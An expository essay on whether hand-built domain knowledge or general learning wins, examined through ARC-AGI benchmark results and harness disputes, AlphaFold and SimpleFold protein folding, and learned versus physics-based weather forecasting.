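The judges' main weakness was that they favoured the majority answer. In one puzzle, coloured cells run down the grid like water, and one test grid adds walls that block the flow. No example contains a wall. Most of the 29 answers ignored the walls, and the judges dismissed the few that handled the walls correctly, treating them as outliers.

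Land submitted his system in December 2025, and ARC Prize announced the result on 3 February 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think surpassed it the same month. Deep Think also explores several lines of reasoning at once, but Google built it for use in any subject. Land had predicted that his lead would shrink as base models improved, and he saw the design as his contribution because it could also be applied to stronger models. In programming, o1-ioi's hand-made selection procedure was similarly surpassed, though Land's design contained far less knowledge of the task. He found that prescribing a method of reasoning in the prompt made results worse.

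The contest systems, which run offline on limited hardware, improved just as sharply. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, an article on the news site Paktechstan, reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2026. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. According to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), the system used open-source AI. The specialised systems have therefore kept their advantage in efficiency, but they now reach high scores with help from general models trained by others.

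### ARC-AGI-3 and the two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. The score depends on how many levels a player completes and on how many actions each level takes compared with a human baseline, which is the median among people who completed that level. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1%.

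In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different scores for the same model, each from a different harness (the code that connects the model to the game). The costs are for a whole run of the test, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
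|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The harnesses differ in what the model remembers. Suppose Astra reasons at length after its fifth move and concludes that the blue button rotates an arm. In the Standard harness, Astra keeps this conclusion only if it writes it in its notes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning between moves. When the conversation grows too long, the adapter also compacts it, replacing earlier material with a shorter version so that the model can continue. Astra then doesn't have to work out the game again at every move, which explains how the better runs could also be cheaper.

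OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for these settings in July. Its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action and its oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the same measure.

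The adapter can be seen as a general tool, because it contains no information about the games and OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in its programming product, Codex. Human testers also remembered their reasoning from one move to the next, so the adapter arguably makes the comparison with people fairer. Faisal reports that an adapter also helped Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% with one and 49.8% without.

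The other reading is that the adapter supplies structure that does part of the work being tested. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should manage with the Standard harness, where the model must decide what to remember. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that rival developers cannot use OpenAI's adapter, which makes scores harder to compare.

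The first reading is more convincing on whether people built in knowledge of the field, because nobody would have to rewrite the adapter for another task. The second is right about comparisons between models. Much of the press compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement in two months. Memory alone can't explain Astra's result, since Sol had also kept its reasoning when it scored 38.3% on the public games.

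Other harnesses give the model more help, including a method for solving the games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists agents that scored between 99% and 100% on the public games in July, before Astra's release, at costs from $400 to $2,986. Their developers, who could study the public games beforehand, had the model write a program that simulates the game, check it against what had happened so far and use it to plan. Strands Agents, which makes a general kit for building AI agents, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, a model that scored 30.16% on ARC Prize's own test.

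The gap between harnesses remained in later models. Faisal reports that by November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with an adapter but 70.3% on the Standard harness. The highest Standard score in the article was 81.2%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

### Chollet's case for program search

Chollet has long argued that deep learning needs to be combined with program search. In his view, neural networks are good at quick, approximate judgements about things that resemble their training data. A program is exact, and two or three examples can be enough to test it, because it either reproduces them or fails. Program search is difficult because there are so many possible programs, but a neural network could narrow the options. If a network reduced the 100 operations in the earlier example to five plausible ones at each step, the trillion six-step chains would shrink to 15,625. AlphaGo's policy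 network similarly made it practical to search for Go moves.

Part of Chollet's case has held up well. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) concludes from the 2024 contest that scaling up the older kind of deep learning was not enough, and GPT-4o's low score supports this. Chollet also suggested that o3 worked by searching through programs expressed in ordinary language, although OpenAI did not confirm this. Many of Land's successful answers were Python programs that a model wrote and, in the public run, also tested and corrected.

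But general models learned through training to propose and test rules, without a hand-built language of grid operations. Astra invented its own shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote separate tools for a maze game, first to find a path, then to fight guards, and then to predict patrols. The evidence therefore supports combining learning with search and programs, but gives little support to the idea that people must design the combination.

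Hand-written search still has a large cost advantage. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle, over 5,000 times cheaper than NVARC. Combining the two on a small budget raised the score on the contest leaderboard to 31.53%, though this is far below what Chen's system achieved in the same contest.

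### What ARC Prize claims

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and says its benchmarks measure the remaining gap between AI and that standard. After Astra's result, it reported that the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in the adapter. It called this a "material milestone" but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. ARC Prize had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

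High scores may also reflect more preparation than Chollet intended. Developers can train on 1,000 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and on any number of computer-generated imitations. *ARC Prize 2025* argues that the reasoning of leading models remains tied to the knowledge covered in their training. Because the test puzzles are hidden, a model can't memorise their answers, but it can still learn the kinds of rules that puzzle designers tend to choose.

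*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* makes the more basic objection that a solver can try many combinations of known operations on a puzzle from the first benchmark and check each against the examples, whereas most real problems come with neither a list of operations nor a way to test solutions in advance. ARC-AGI-3 partly addresses this, because players have to discover what their actions do. But they can experiment at little risk, which doctors and engineers often cannot. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

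## Protein structure prediction

Working out the shape of a single protein in a laboratory usually takes months or years, so learning algorithms in this field have few examples to learn from. Expert knowledge should be especially valuable when examples are scarce, and in 2020 AlphaFold 2, a system designed around such knowledge, won the field's main contest, CASP, by a wide margin.

A protein is a chain built from 20 common kinds of amino acid, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Reading the sequence is cheap, so biologists want to predict the position of every atom from the sequence alone. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) estimated that laboratories had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, while billions of sequences were known.

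The contest, CASP, has taken place every two years since 1994. Entrants receive sequences whose structures nobody has published, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory results. One of the scores, GDT, averages the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions. If these are 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, the score is 70. According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, accuracy improved slowly until 2016, and methods still could not predict the structures of difficult proteins accurately.

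Some researchers tried to simulate the physical forces that fold a protein, but this took too much computation even for proteins of moderate size. Others looked for clues in the evolutionary history of proteins. DeepMind's first AlphaFold was the best entrant on about a third of the targets in the 2018 CASP competition. Like other systems of its generation, it used neural networks borrowed from image recognition and treated evolutionary clues as a kind of picture.

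For the 2020 contest, DeepMind replaced this design with a new one based on the biology and geometry of proteins. AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms along the protein's backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. The computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi noted in the blog post *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that AlphaFold 2 was best on 88 of 97 targets. The result seemed to support Danilo Rezende's remark, in Nielsen's notes, that protein folding had advanced by combining learning with knowledge of the field.

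### What AlphaFold 2 builds in

AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for related proteins, mostly from other species, and lines up their sequences position by position. Suppose amino acid 12 has a positive charge and amino acid 47 a negative one in half of the relatives, and the charges are reversed in the other half. Opposite charges attract, so the two positions probably touch in the folded protein. When a mutation changed one of them, the protein kept working only if the other changed to match.

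A few relatives are not enough to find such pairs. A protein of 100 amino acids has 4,950 pairs of positions. If every position had one of two charges at random, about 155 pairs would have opposite charges in all of five sequences by chance. With 30 sequences, the expected number is about 0.000005. Real relatives give weaker evidence than independent sequences would, because they inherit similarities from common ancestors. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy dropped substantially below about 30 aligned sequences and improved little above 100.

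They also reran the predictions for the contest's proteins without two large databases of sequences, many of them from microbes in soil and seawater. Removing either database lowered the average score by less than 1 GDT point, but removing both lowered it by 6.1. Scores for most proteins barely changed, while a few fell by more than 20 points.

AlphaFold 2 also keeps a table with one entry for every pair of amino acids, which describes how the two relate in space. The entries have to agree with each other. If amino acid A is 4 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A can't be more than 9 from C. The network therefore updates the entry for each pair $(i, j)$ using every third amino acid $k$. Leaving out some scaling steps, one of these triangle updates adds a learned function of

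$$\sum_k a_{ik} \odot b_{jk}$$

where $a_{ik}$ and $b_{jk}$ are lists of numbers computed from the entries for the other two sides of the triangle, and $\odot$ multiplies them number by number. The update doesn't enforce the rule about distances, but it gives the network the information needed to learn it. It is expensive, because a protein of 300 amino acids has 90,000 table entries and each one needs a sum over 300 triangles.

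The last part of the network produces the 3D structure. It gives each amino acid a position and an orientation, and its attention scores depend partly on distances between points attached to the amino acids. Turning the whole protein by a rotation $R$ and moving it by $\mathbf{t}$ leaves these distances unchanged:

$$\lVert (R\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{t}) - (R\mathbf{y} + \mathbf{t}) \rVert = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{y} \rVert$$

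AlphaFold 2 has a mechanism called invariant point attention, which uses distances between points because rotation doesn't change them. For example, the points (0, 0) and (3, 4) are 5 apart, and they are still 5 apart after a quarter turn moves them to (0, 0) and (−4, 3). AlphaFold 2 therefore doesn't have to learn that a rotated protein is the same protein.

Removing parts of the network gives some idea of what each contributes. Networks with only one of the two kinds of triangle update were still highly accurate, though networks with both did better. The complicated rotation-respecting module mattered less than its prominence suggested. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing most of the module's complexity had "only a modest effect" on accuracy. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, AlQuraishi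 listed the removal of invariant point attention first among his surprises.

Paper Notes' *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction* summarises finer tests on OpenFold, an open version of AlphaFold 2. The tests used the TM-score, which measures how well overall shapes match on a scale from 0 to 1. Erasing the pair table caused a large loss, while the effect of skipping the triangle multiplication varied greatly between proteins. The largest losses, with medians of 0.77 and 0.83, came from skipping the small ordinary networks that process each entry separately, a standard part of any transformer. These numbers probably overstate how much the design needs each part, because a network trained without a part can learn to compensate.

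Much of AlphaFold 2 was general-purpose. It learned from examples where to place hydrogen bonds, which hold much of a protein's shape together, without being given a formula for them. It also learned to interpret aligned protein sequences by filling in hidden amino acids, the way some language models learn from text by filling in hidden words. The main training runs took about 11 days on 128 TPU cores.

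### What AlphaFold 3 removed

AlphaFold 3 (2024) had to handle DNA, RNA and drug molecules as well as proteins, which was awkward with a module designed around amino acids. DeepMind replaced that module with a diffusion model, a general type of model also used to generate images. During training, the program adds random noise to the atoms' coordinates, and the network learns to predict the true coordinates. To make a prediction, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

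The diffusion module learns that orientation doesn't matter by training on randomly rotated and shifted structures, instead of having rotational symmetry built in. DeepMind also dropped the penalties that had kept AlphaFold 2's bonds chemically plausible, and cut the processing of aligned sequences from 48 network blocks to four. It kept the pair table and the triangle updates, still in 48 blocks.

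AlphaFold 3 predicted single proteins significantly more accurately than AlphaFold-Multimer 2.3, a later version of AlphaFold 2. On 164 proteins with several separately folding parts, *M-DeepAssembly* reports an average TM-score of 0.610 for AlphaFold 2 and 0.645 for AlphaFold 3. AlphaFold 3 was also trained on more recent structures, so the gain may not come from its simpler design, but the simplification clearly did not reduce accuracy much. The paper's own specialised method, which assembles such proteins from their parts, scored 0.704.

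AlphaFold 3 also beat most specialised tools for other molecules. It placed drug-like molecules on proteins more accurately than established docking programs, even though those programs received information from the solved structure. The exception was RNA, where an entry to the 2022 CASP contest that relied on human experts did better.

Removing built-in structure had drawbacks. AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicted orderly shapes for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. DeepMind greatly reduced this error by training the model on predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer, which draws such stretches as long loose loops. AlphaFold 3 thus learned some of the older design's behaviour from its training data. It also sometimes produced the mirror image of part of a molecule, a change that can make a drug useless. This happened in 4.4% of cases in a benchmark of molecules bound to proteins, even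 though the procedure for choosing among the model's predictions penalised such errors.

### Protein language models and SimpleFold

The remaining specialised parts are the search for relatives and the pair table. Protein language models can replace the search. They train on millions of sequences by predicting hidden amino acids, and can learn from this the evolutionary patterns that AlphaFold 2 looks up for each protein. Meta's ESMFold combines the language model ESM-2 with a pair table and triangle updates. It runs faster than AlphaFold 2 because it needs no search, and models of this kind tend to do better than AlphaFold 2 on proteins with few or no known relatives.

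Apple's researchers removed the pair table too. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, built a network of up to 3 billion parameters, about 30 times the size of AlphaFold 2, from standard transformer blocks. It takes its description of the sequence from ESM-2 and generates the atoms' coordinates by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Training mixes each true coordinate $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$, and the network learns to predict the direction from noise to truth:

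$$x_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,\epsilon, \qquad v = x - \epsilon$$

If the true coordinate is 10, the noise is 2 and $t = 0.75$, the network receives 8 as input and should output a speed of 8, because moving at that speed for the remaining quarter of the path reaches 10. As with AlphaFold 3, random rotations during training replace built-in symmetry. Blopig's *Is attention all you need for protein folding?* describes removing all pairwise processing as the more radical change, since ordinary attention must now make every comparison between amino acids.

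Wang and colleagues compared average TM-scores on 183 proteins from a set called CAMEO22 and on 70 harder ones from the 2020 CASP contest.

| System | Source of evolutionary information | CAMEO22 | CASP14 (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Aligned sequences | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| RoseTTAFold2 | Aligned sequences | 0.864 | 0.802 |
| ESMFold | Language model | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | Language model | 0.837 | 0.720 |
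| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | Language model | 0.803 | 0.611 |
| ESM3 | Language model | 0.746 | 0.534 |

The plain transformer came within 3% of AlphaFold 2 on the easier set. It was about 15% behind on the harder set, though slightly ahead of ESMFold, which has the pair table. Wang and colleagues attribute AlphaFold 2's lead on the harder set to its use of similar proteins' known structures as templates and to its training objective, which rewards a single best answer. But both systems that read aligned sequences did much better on that set than all those that relied on a language model, so the lost evolutionary detail is at least as likely an explanation.

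Larger versions of SimpleFold did better, which is consistent with Sutton's argument. The CASP14 score rose by 0.109 between the 100-million-parameter and 3-billion-parameter models, leaving a gap of 0.125 to AlphaFold 2. If each doubling of parameters kept adding the same average gain, closing that gap would take roughly 150 billion parameters. This may be an underestimate, because the last step, from 1.6 to 3 billion, added only 0.008 despite more than four times as much training data.

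SimpleFold has an advantage with proteins that change shape. In a test on proteins that take one form alone and another when bound to a smaller molecule, SimpleFold's largest version scored 0.893 for covering both forms, compared with 0.864 for AlphaFlow, a version of AlphaFold 2 retrained to predict varied structures. Contests like CASP usually count only one structure as correct, so their scores don't measure this ability.

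SimpleFold-3B, Apple's plain transformer, learned from roughly 9 million structures, of which only about 160,000, or 2%, came from laboratories. AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold had predicted the rest, using their pair tables and triangle updates. SimpleFold-3B therefore shows that an ordinary transformer can learn much of what these specialised systems learned, but not that it could have done so from the laboratory structures alone.

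According to *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), language models trained only on protein sequences proved insufficient, and their developers also brought structure back as a separate source of information. In SaProt, each token combines an amino acid with a letter for the local shape of the chain. The letters come from Foldseek, a program that writes a 3D backbone in a short alphabet so that computers can search structures as if they were text. S-PLM instead trains a sequence network and a structure network to give matching descriptions of the same protein. Structure tokens do not guarantee accurate folding, however, since ESM3 also has them and is the weakest system in the table.

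Rezaee reviewed 186 papers on nine kinds of data, including tables, graphs and molecules, and found that specialised parts had returned in the same way in several fields. He concludes that specialisation "is relocated rather than eliminated". His review is the broadest recent case against the full replacement of specialised parts, although one person selected all the papers. It covers models that handle structure through language, so it is weak evidence about SimpleFold, which works directly on coordinates, but his description does fit SimpleFold's training data.

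### Built-in symmetry and learned symmetry

AlphaFold 3 and SimpleFold both learned rotations from examples, whereas Kyle Cranmer's lattice problems needed built-in symmetry. His essay *The Bittersweet Lesson* (2025) discusses more generally when building in symmetry helps and when a large model can learn it from augmented data.

Much of the difference comes from the number of equivalent cases, which random examples can cover for rotations but not for the lattice symmetry. About 15,000 orientations, spaced 10 degrees apart, cover every rotation of a protein, whatever its size. A single step in the early stage of AlphaFold 3's training used 12,288 noisy copies of structures. The lattice of 10 points described earlier has quadrillions of equivalent versions, and each additional point multiplies that number by 36.

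Adly's *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* tested the trade-off between built-in symmetry and training data on an artificial task with a small set of rotations. In theory, building in a symmetry with eight equivalent versions should cut the data needed by a factor of eight. A network without the symmetry exactly matched the built-in version when it trained on rotated copies and averaged its answers over all rotations. The averaging matters because it makes the output symmetrical whatever the network has learned, but it is practical only when there are few versions to average over.

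Networks with the wrong symmetry built in performed worse than networks with none. A network would have the wrong symmetry if it treated a protein and its mirror image as the same. Reflection preserves every distance between atoms, just as rotation does, but life uses left-handed amino acids almost exclusively. Even a true symmetry can hide useful information when some versions of an object are more common in the data. Cups in photographs are nearly always upright, and a network that ignores orientation can't use that fact.

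Large-scale pretraining can also substitute for built-in symmetry. In particle physics, Breso-Pla, Greif and colleagues compared L-GATr, which has the symmetries of special relativity built in, with OmniLearn, which relies on pretraining. The two models performed about equally well on three difficult tasks, within the precision the data allowed. Built-in symmetry therefore seems most valuable when an input has too many equivalent versions to sample, or when data is too scarce for pretraining. Folding single proteins meets neither condition now that developers can train on millions of predicted structures.

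### Laboratory structures and the record of evolution

Every system in this contest depends on the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein structures determined in laboratories. Rothman (2023) stresses in *Starting at Go* that AlphaFold was built on decades of this experimental work. If each of the 100,000 proteins had taken just six months, the total would be 50,000 years of labour. Predicted structures also depend on the archive, because the networks that made them learned from it.

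The other half of the data is protein sequences produced by evolution. One database that AlphaFold 2 searched covers 2.2 billion sequences, each from an organism whose proteins worked well enough for it to survive. AlphaFold 3 processes aligned sequences much less than AlphaFold 2 does, but its accuracy still falls in much the same way when a protein has few relatives. SimpleFold needs no search because it relies on the evolutionary record stored in ESM-2's parameters.

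Biology also lacks a fast equivalent of self-play, because only an experiment can confirm a new protein structure. Jumper and colleagues improved AlphaFold 2 considerably by retraining it on its own most confident predictions, but nothing in that procedure corrects a confident mistake. An accurate and fast physical simulation could verify predictions, but the field turned to evolutionary data because such a simulation is hard to build.

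## Weather forecasting

Meteorologists, unlike protein researchers, have a physical simulation accurate and fast enough to use every day. Learned systems have nevertheless overtaken it on most standard measures since 2022, and they need far less computing power to run. But they were trained on data that a physics model helped to produce, and most still need one to estimate the current state of the atmosphere.

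### How a physics model makes a forecast

Numerical weather prediction divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and stores the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity of each cell. A computer uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate how each cell changes over the next few minutes, and repeats this step until it reaches the forecast date. Suppose the cells are 9 km wide, the wind blows from the west at 10 metres per second, and a cell's western neighbour is 1°C colder than it is. In five minutes the air moves 3 km, a third of a cell, so the cell cools by about 0.33°C.

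Clouds and turbulence are often smaller than a grid cell, so scientists write separate formulas, called parametrisations, for their average effect. Smaller cells reduce the need for these formulas, but halving the cells' width quadruples their number, and in a simple scheme the time step must halve too, which makes eight times as much calculation.

The forecast also needs a starting value for every cell, and most cells contain no instruments. Forecasters fill the gaps through data assimilation, which combines new observations with a recent forecast. For a single temperature $x$, the version used at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) amounts to minimising

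$$J(x) = \frac{(x - x_b)^2}{\sigma_b^2} + \sum_t \frac{(y_t - M_t(x))^2}{\sigma_o^2}$$

Here $x_b$ is the earlier forecast, $y_t$ is an observation at time $t$, and $M_t(x)$ is the value that the physics model predicts for time $t$ if it starts from $x$. The two $\sigma$s are the typical errors of the forecast and the observations. If the forecast was 20°C with a typical error of 1°C, and a thermometer reads 22°C at the start with a typical error of 0.5°C, the best estimate is 21.6°C. The real calculation adjusts millions of values together and finds the slopes with the same backward method as backpropagation. Meteorologists call the result an analysis.

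ECMWF's main physics forecast, HRES, uses grid cells about 9 km wide on 137 vertical levels and extends ten days ahead. Because small errors in the estimate of the atmosphere's current state grow quickly, ECMWF also runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. If 15 of them predict rain, the estimated chance of rain is 30%.

### Learned forecasters

A learned forecaster replaces the physical equations with a neural network, usually trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) learned to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. Each state has 227 values at each of about a million points, or about 236 million numbers in total, but 39 years of ERA5 contain only about 57,000 states at six-hour intervals. For a ten-day forecast, GraphCast runs 40 times, with each prediction serving as input to the next.

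Errors build up along this chain. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) describes how two competing models limit them. Huawei's Pangu-Weather has separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, so it can forecast 60 hours ahead in four steps. FuXi, from a team in Shanghai, uses three networks in turn, each tuned for a different five-day period.

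DeepMind reported that GraphCast beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time (how far ahead a forecast is), and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. But training on squared error blurs its forecasts. If a storm will bring a town winds of either 10 or 30 metres per second, with equal probability, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 20 metres per second, even though that speed will not occur.

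DeepMind's GenCast (2024) addressed this by generating an ensemble with a diffusion model, the type of model that AlphaFold 3 uses for atoms. Researchers usually score ensembles with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better:

$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|$$

$X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast, and $y$ is the outcome. If the storm hits and the wind reaches 30, a single forecast of 20 scores 10. An ensemble split equally between 10 and 30 has an average error of 10 and an average difference between draws of 10. Its score is the average error minus half the average difference, which is 5. ECMWF and DeepMind have since trained networks directly on versions of this score.

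GenCast beat the best classical systems in 97% of tests, according to Punto Informatico's *Google svela l'AI meteo che usa i dati satellitari in tempo reale*. Its advantage shrinks at longer lead times. In *U-Cast* (2026), GenCast's forecast error (CRPS) for near-surface wind was 18% lower than the physics ensemble's at the shortest of three lead times and 4% lower at the longest.

The network's design seems to matter less than one might expect. GraphCast passes information along a mesh built to cover a globe, whereas U-Cast is a U-Net, a convolutional design from medical imaging. U-Cast beat the physics ensemble on 92.9% of combinations of variable and lead time, by 5.0% on average. It also did 0.21% better than GenCast on average, although its grid spacing is six times as wide. The test compared both models on the coarse grid, so it did not measure the finer detail that GenCast produces.

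ECMWF put its own learned system, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into operation in February 2025 and added an ensemble version that July. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS had 5 to 15% lower errors than the physics model for most variables in the medium range. *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, also from ECMWF, reports gains of up to 25% for the ensemble but worse temperature forecasts at the 100-hectopascal level, roughly 16 km up. A ten-day AIFS forecast runs in minutes on graphics processors and uses about a thousandth of the usual energy, according to *Beyond Resolution* (2025). *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports that a version that also forecasts waves had about 10% less error in wave height than ECMWF's operational wave model, a gain of roughly one day in lead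 time.

Rain has been harder for AI models to forecast. *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* (2026) describes Laxmi, a model fine-tuned on satellite estimates of rainfall. For rain one day ahead, Laxmi's error (CRPS) was 19.3% lower than that of AIFS and 20.1% lower than that of the physics model, which implies that AIFS was only about 1% better than the physics model. The test compared all three with the satellite product used to fine-tune Laxmi, which probably favoured Laxmi.

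Google's WeatherNext 3, released in September 2026, forecasts every hour on a 0.1-degree surface grid, which removes much of the physics models' advantage in detail. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) calls the gap between the physics ensemble and learned models "generally quite large". Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) claims up to an extra day of warning for cyclones.

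### What learned systems take from the physics model

ECMWF produced ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, by running an older version of its physics model over decades of observations and correcting it through data assimilation. A network trained on ERA5 can become more accurate than that physics model because observations kept the reconstruction close to what the atmosphere actually did, whereas a ten-day physics forecast has no such correction and drifts away. *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* (Jacobs) reports that Daryl Kleist of NOAA, the US weather agency, attributes much of the learned models' skill to their training on analyses.

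NOAA says that a 16-day forecast with its learned model uses 0.3% of the computing resources of its physics model. Kleist points out that this figure excludes training. It also excludes the work of producing the training data and each forecast's starting state. A country that switched off its physics model would need another source for both.

AIFS also starts from the physics model's current analysis, so a change to that model can make AIFS forecasts less accurate. When ECMWF upgraded the physics in May 2026, the new starting states made AIFS forecasts worse, most of all in the Arctic. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* explains that training on analyses from the new version recovered part of the loss. Even then, AIFS generally forecast Arctic temperatures near the ground better than the upgraded physics model did.

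### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

The equations of motion apply to weather that has never occurred, but a network may fail outside the range of its training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested this in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026; preprint August 2025). For every land cell outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they took as records the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. In 2020, ERA5 contained 162,751 cases that broke heat records, 32,991 that broke cold records and 53,345 that broke wind records. Neighbouring cells in one heatwave count separately, so the number of independent events was much smaller.

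Across all weather over land in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models forecast wind better. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, with the widest gap at short lead times. The learned models also predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. The results were the same for 2018. *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) quotes Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, calling the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics models too quickly.

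Part of this pattern would appear even if the learned models were perfect at what they were trained to do. Suppose that on many similar days the temperature is equally likely to be any whole number from 35 to 41°C, and the record is 39°C. The best forecast of the average is 38°C. Days that break the record average 40.5°C, so the forecast looks 2.5°C too low on those days, and 3°C too low on days that reach 41°C. HRES simulates one possible future instead of averaging over many. Its simulation sometimes overshoots, and a test limited to records rewards overshooting. Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and also examined cases in which both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record. HRES still did better, but this check doesn't remove the difference between forecasting an average and simulating one possible future.

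Biegert and colleagues used the same statistical procedure to convert each single forecast into a range of probabilities, then scored the results. On 2020 data, GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative about extremes in most settings, including at record thresholds. The researchers fitted the procedure to the same data they scored it on, so the scores show how much information the forecasts contained rather than how well a forecaster could have used it at the time.

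Ensembles provide a more direct test. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics ensemble over land in 2022. It also includes the physics ensemble after a statistical correction of its bias and spread, because weather services routinely apply such corrections. The first two columns are for forecasts three days ahead. The second uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the record was broken and 0 if it wasn't.

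| System | CRPS, all temperatures | Brier score, heat records | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics ensemble | baseline | baseline | 39–45% |
| Physics ensemble, corrected | 14% lower | 14% lower | 9–16% |
| GenCast, operational version | 17% lower | 21% lower | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% lower | 24% lower | 9–17% |

Simple statistical methods removed most of the physics ensemble's complete misses, but the learned ensembles still gave better probabilities. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than all 50 physics forecasts made 36 hours earlier and all 50 made 12 hours earlier, while the learned ensembles assigned it a substantial probability. At 5,778 weather stations, whose readings neither learned system had trained on directly, the learned ensembles completely missed 50–52% of heat records, compared with 62–63% for the physics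 ensemble. These miss rates are high partly because a station can be hotter than the average of its grid cell.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) added cold and wind and tested four learned ensembles on the same year. Two days ahead, their error was 18–34% lower than the physics ensemble's for heat and 34–41% lower for cold, measured by a version of CRPS that counts only the part of the forecast beyond the record. Ten days ahead, it was 2–10% lower for heat and 9–17% lower for cold. For wind at two days, three of the learned systems were 16–19% better than the physics ensemble, but a small version of GenCast was 29% worse.

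About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat records came from raising fewer false alarms on days when no record fell. On the records that did fall, its full forecast was 3.1% worse than the physics ensemble's. False alarms matter to anyone who issues warnings, but a low false-alarm rate is weak evidence of how well a system predicts the severity of a heatwave.

The choice of reference data can also reverse the ranking. When forecasts were judged against ECMWF's operational analyses instead of ERA5, the three systems trained only on ERA5 had 43–61% higher CRPS for temperature than the physics ensemble at two days. WeatherNext 2, also trained on those analyses, had 31% lower CRPS than the ensemble. In the older comparison of single forecasts, the learned models had smaller errors than HRES on temperature records when ERA5 was the reference, but HRES had the smallest errors when its own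 analyses were the reference. HRES forecast the intensity of wind records more accurately with either reference.

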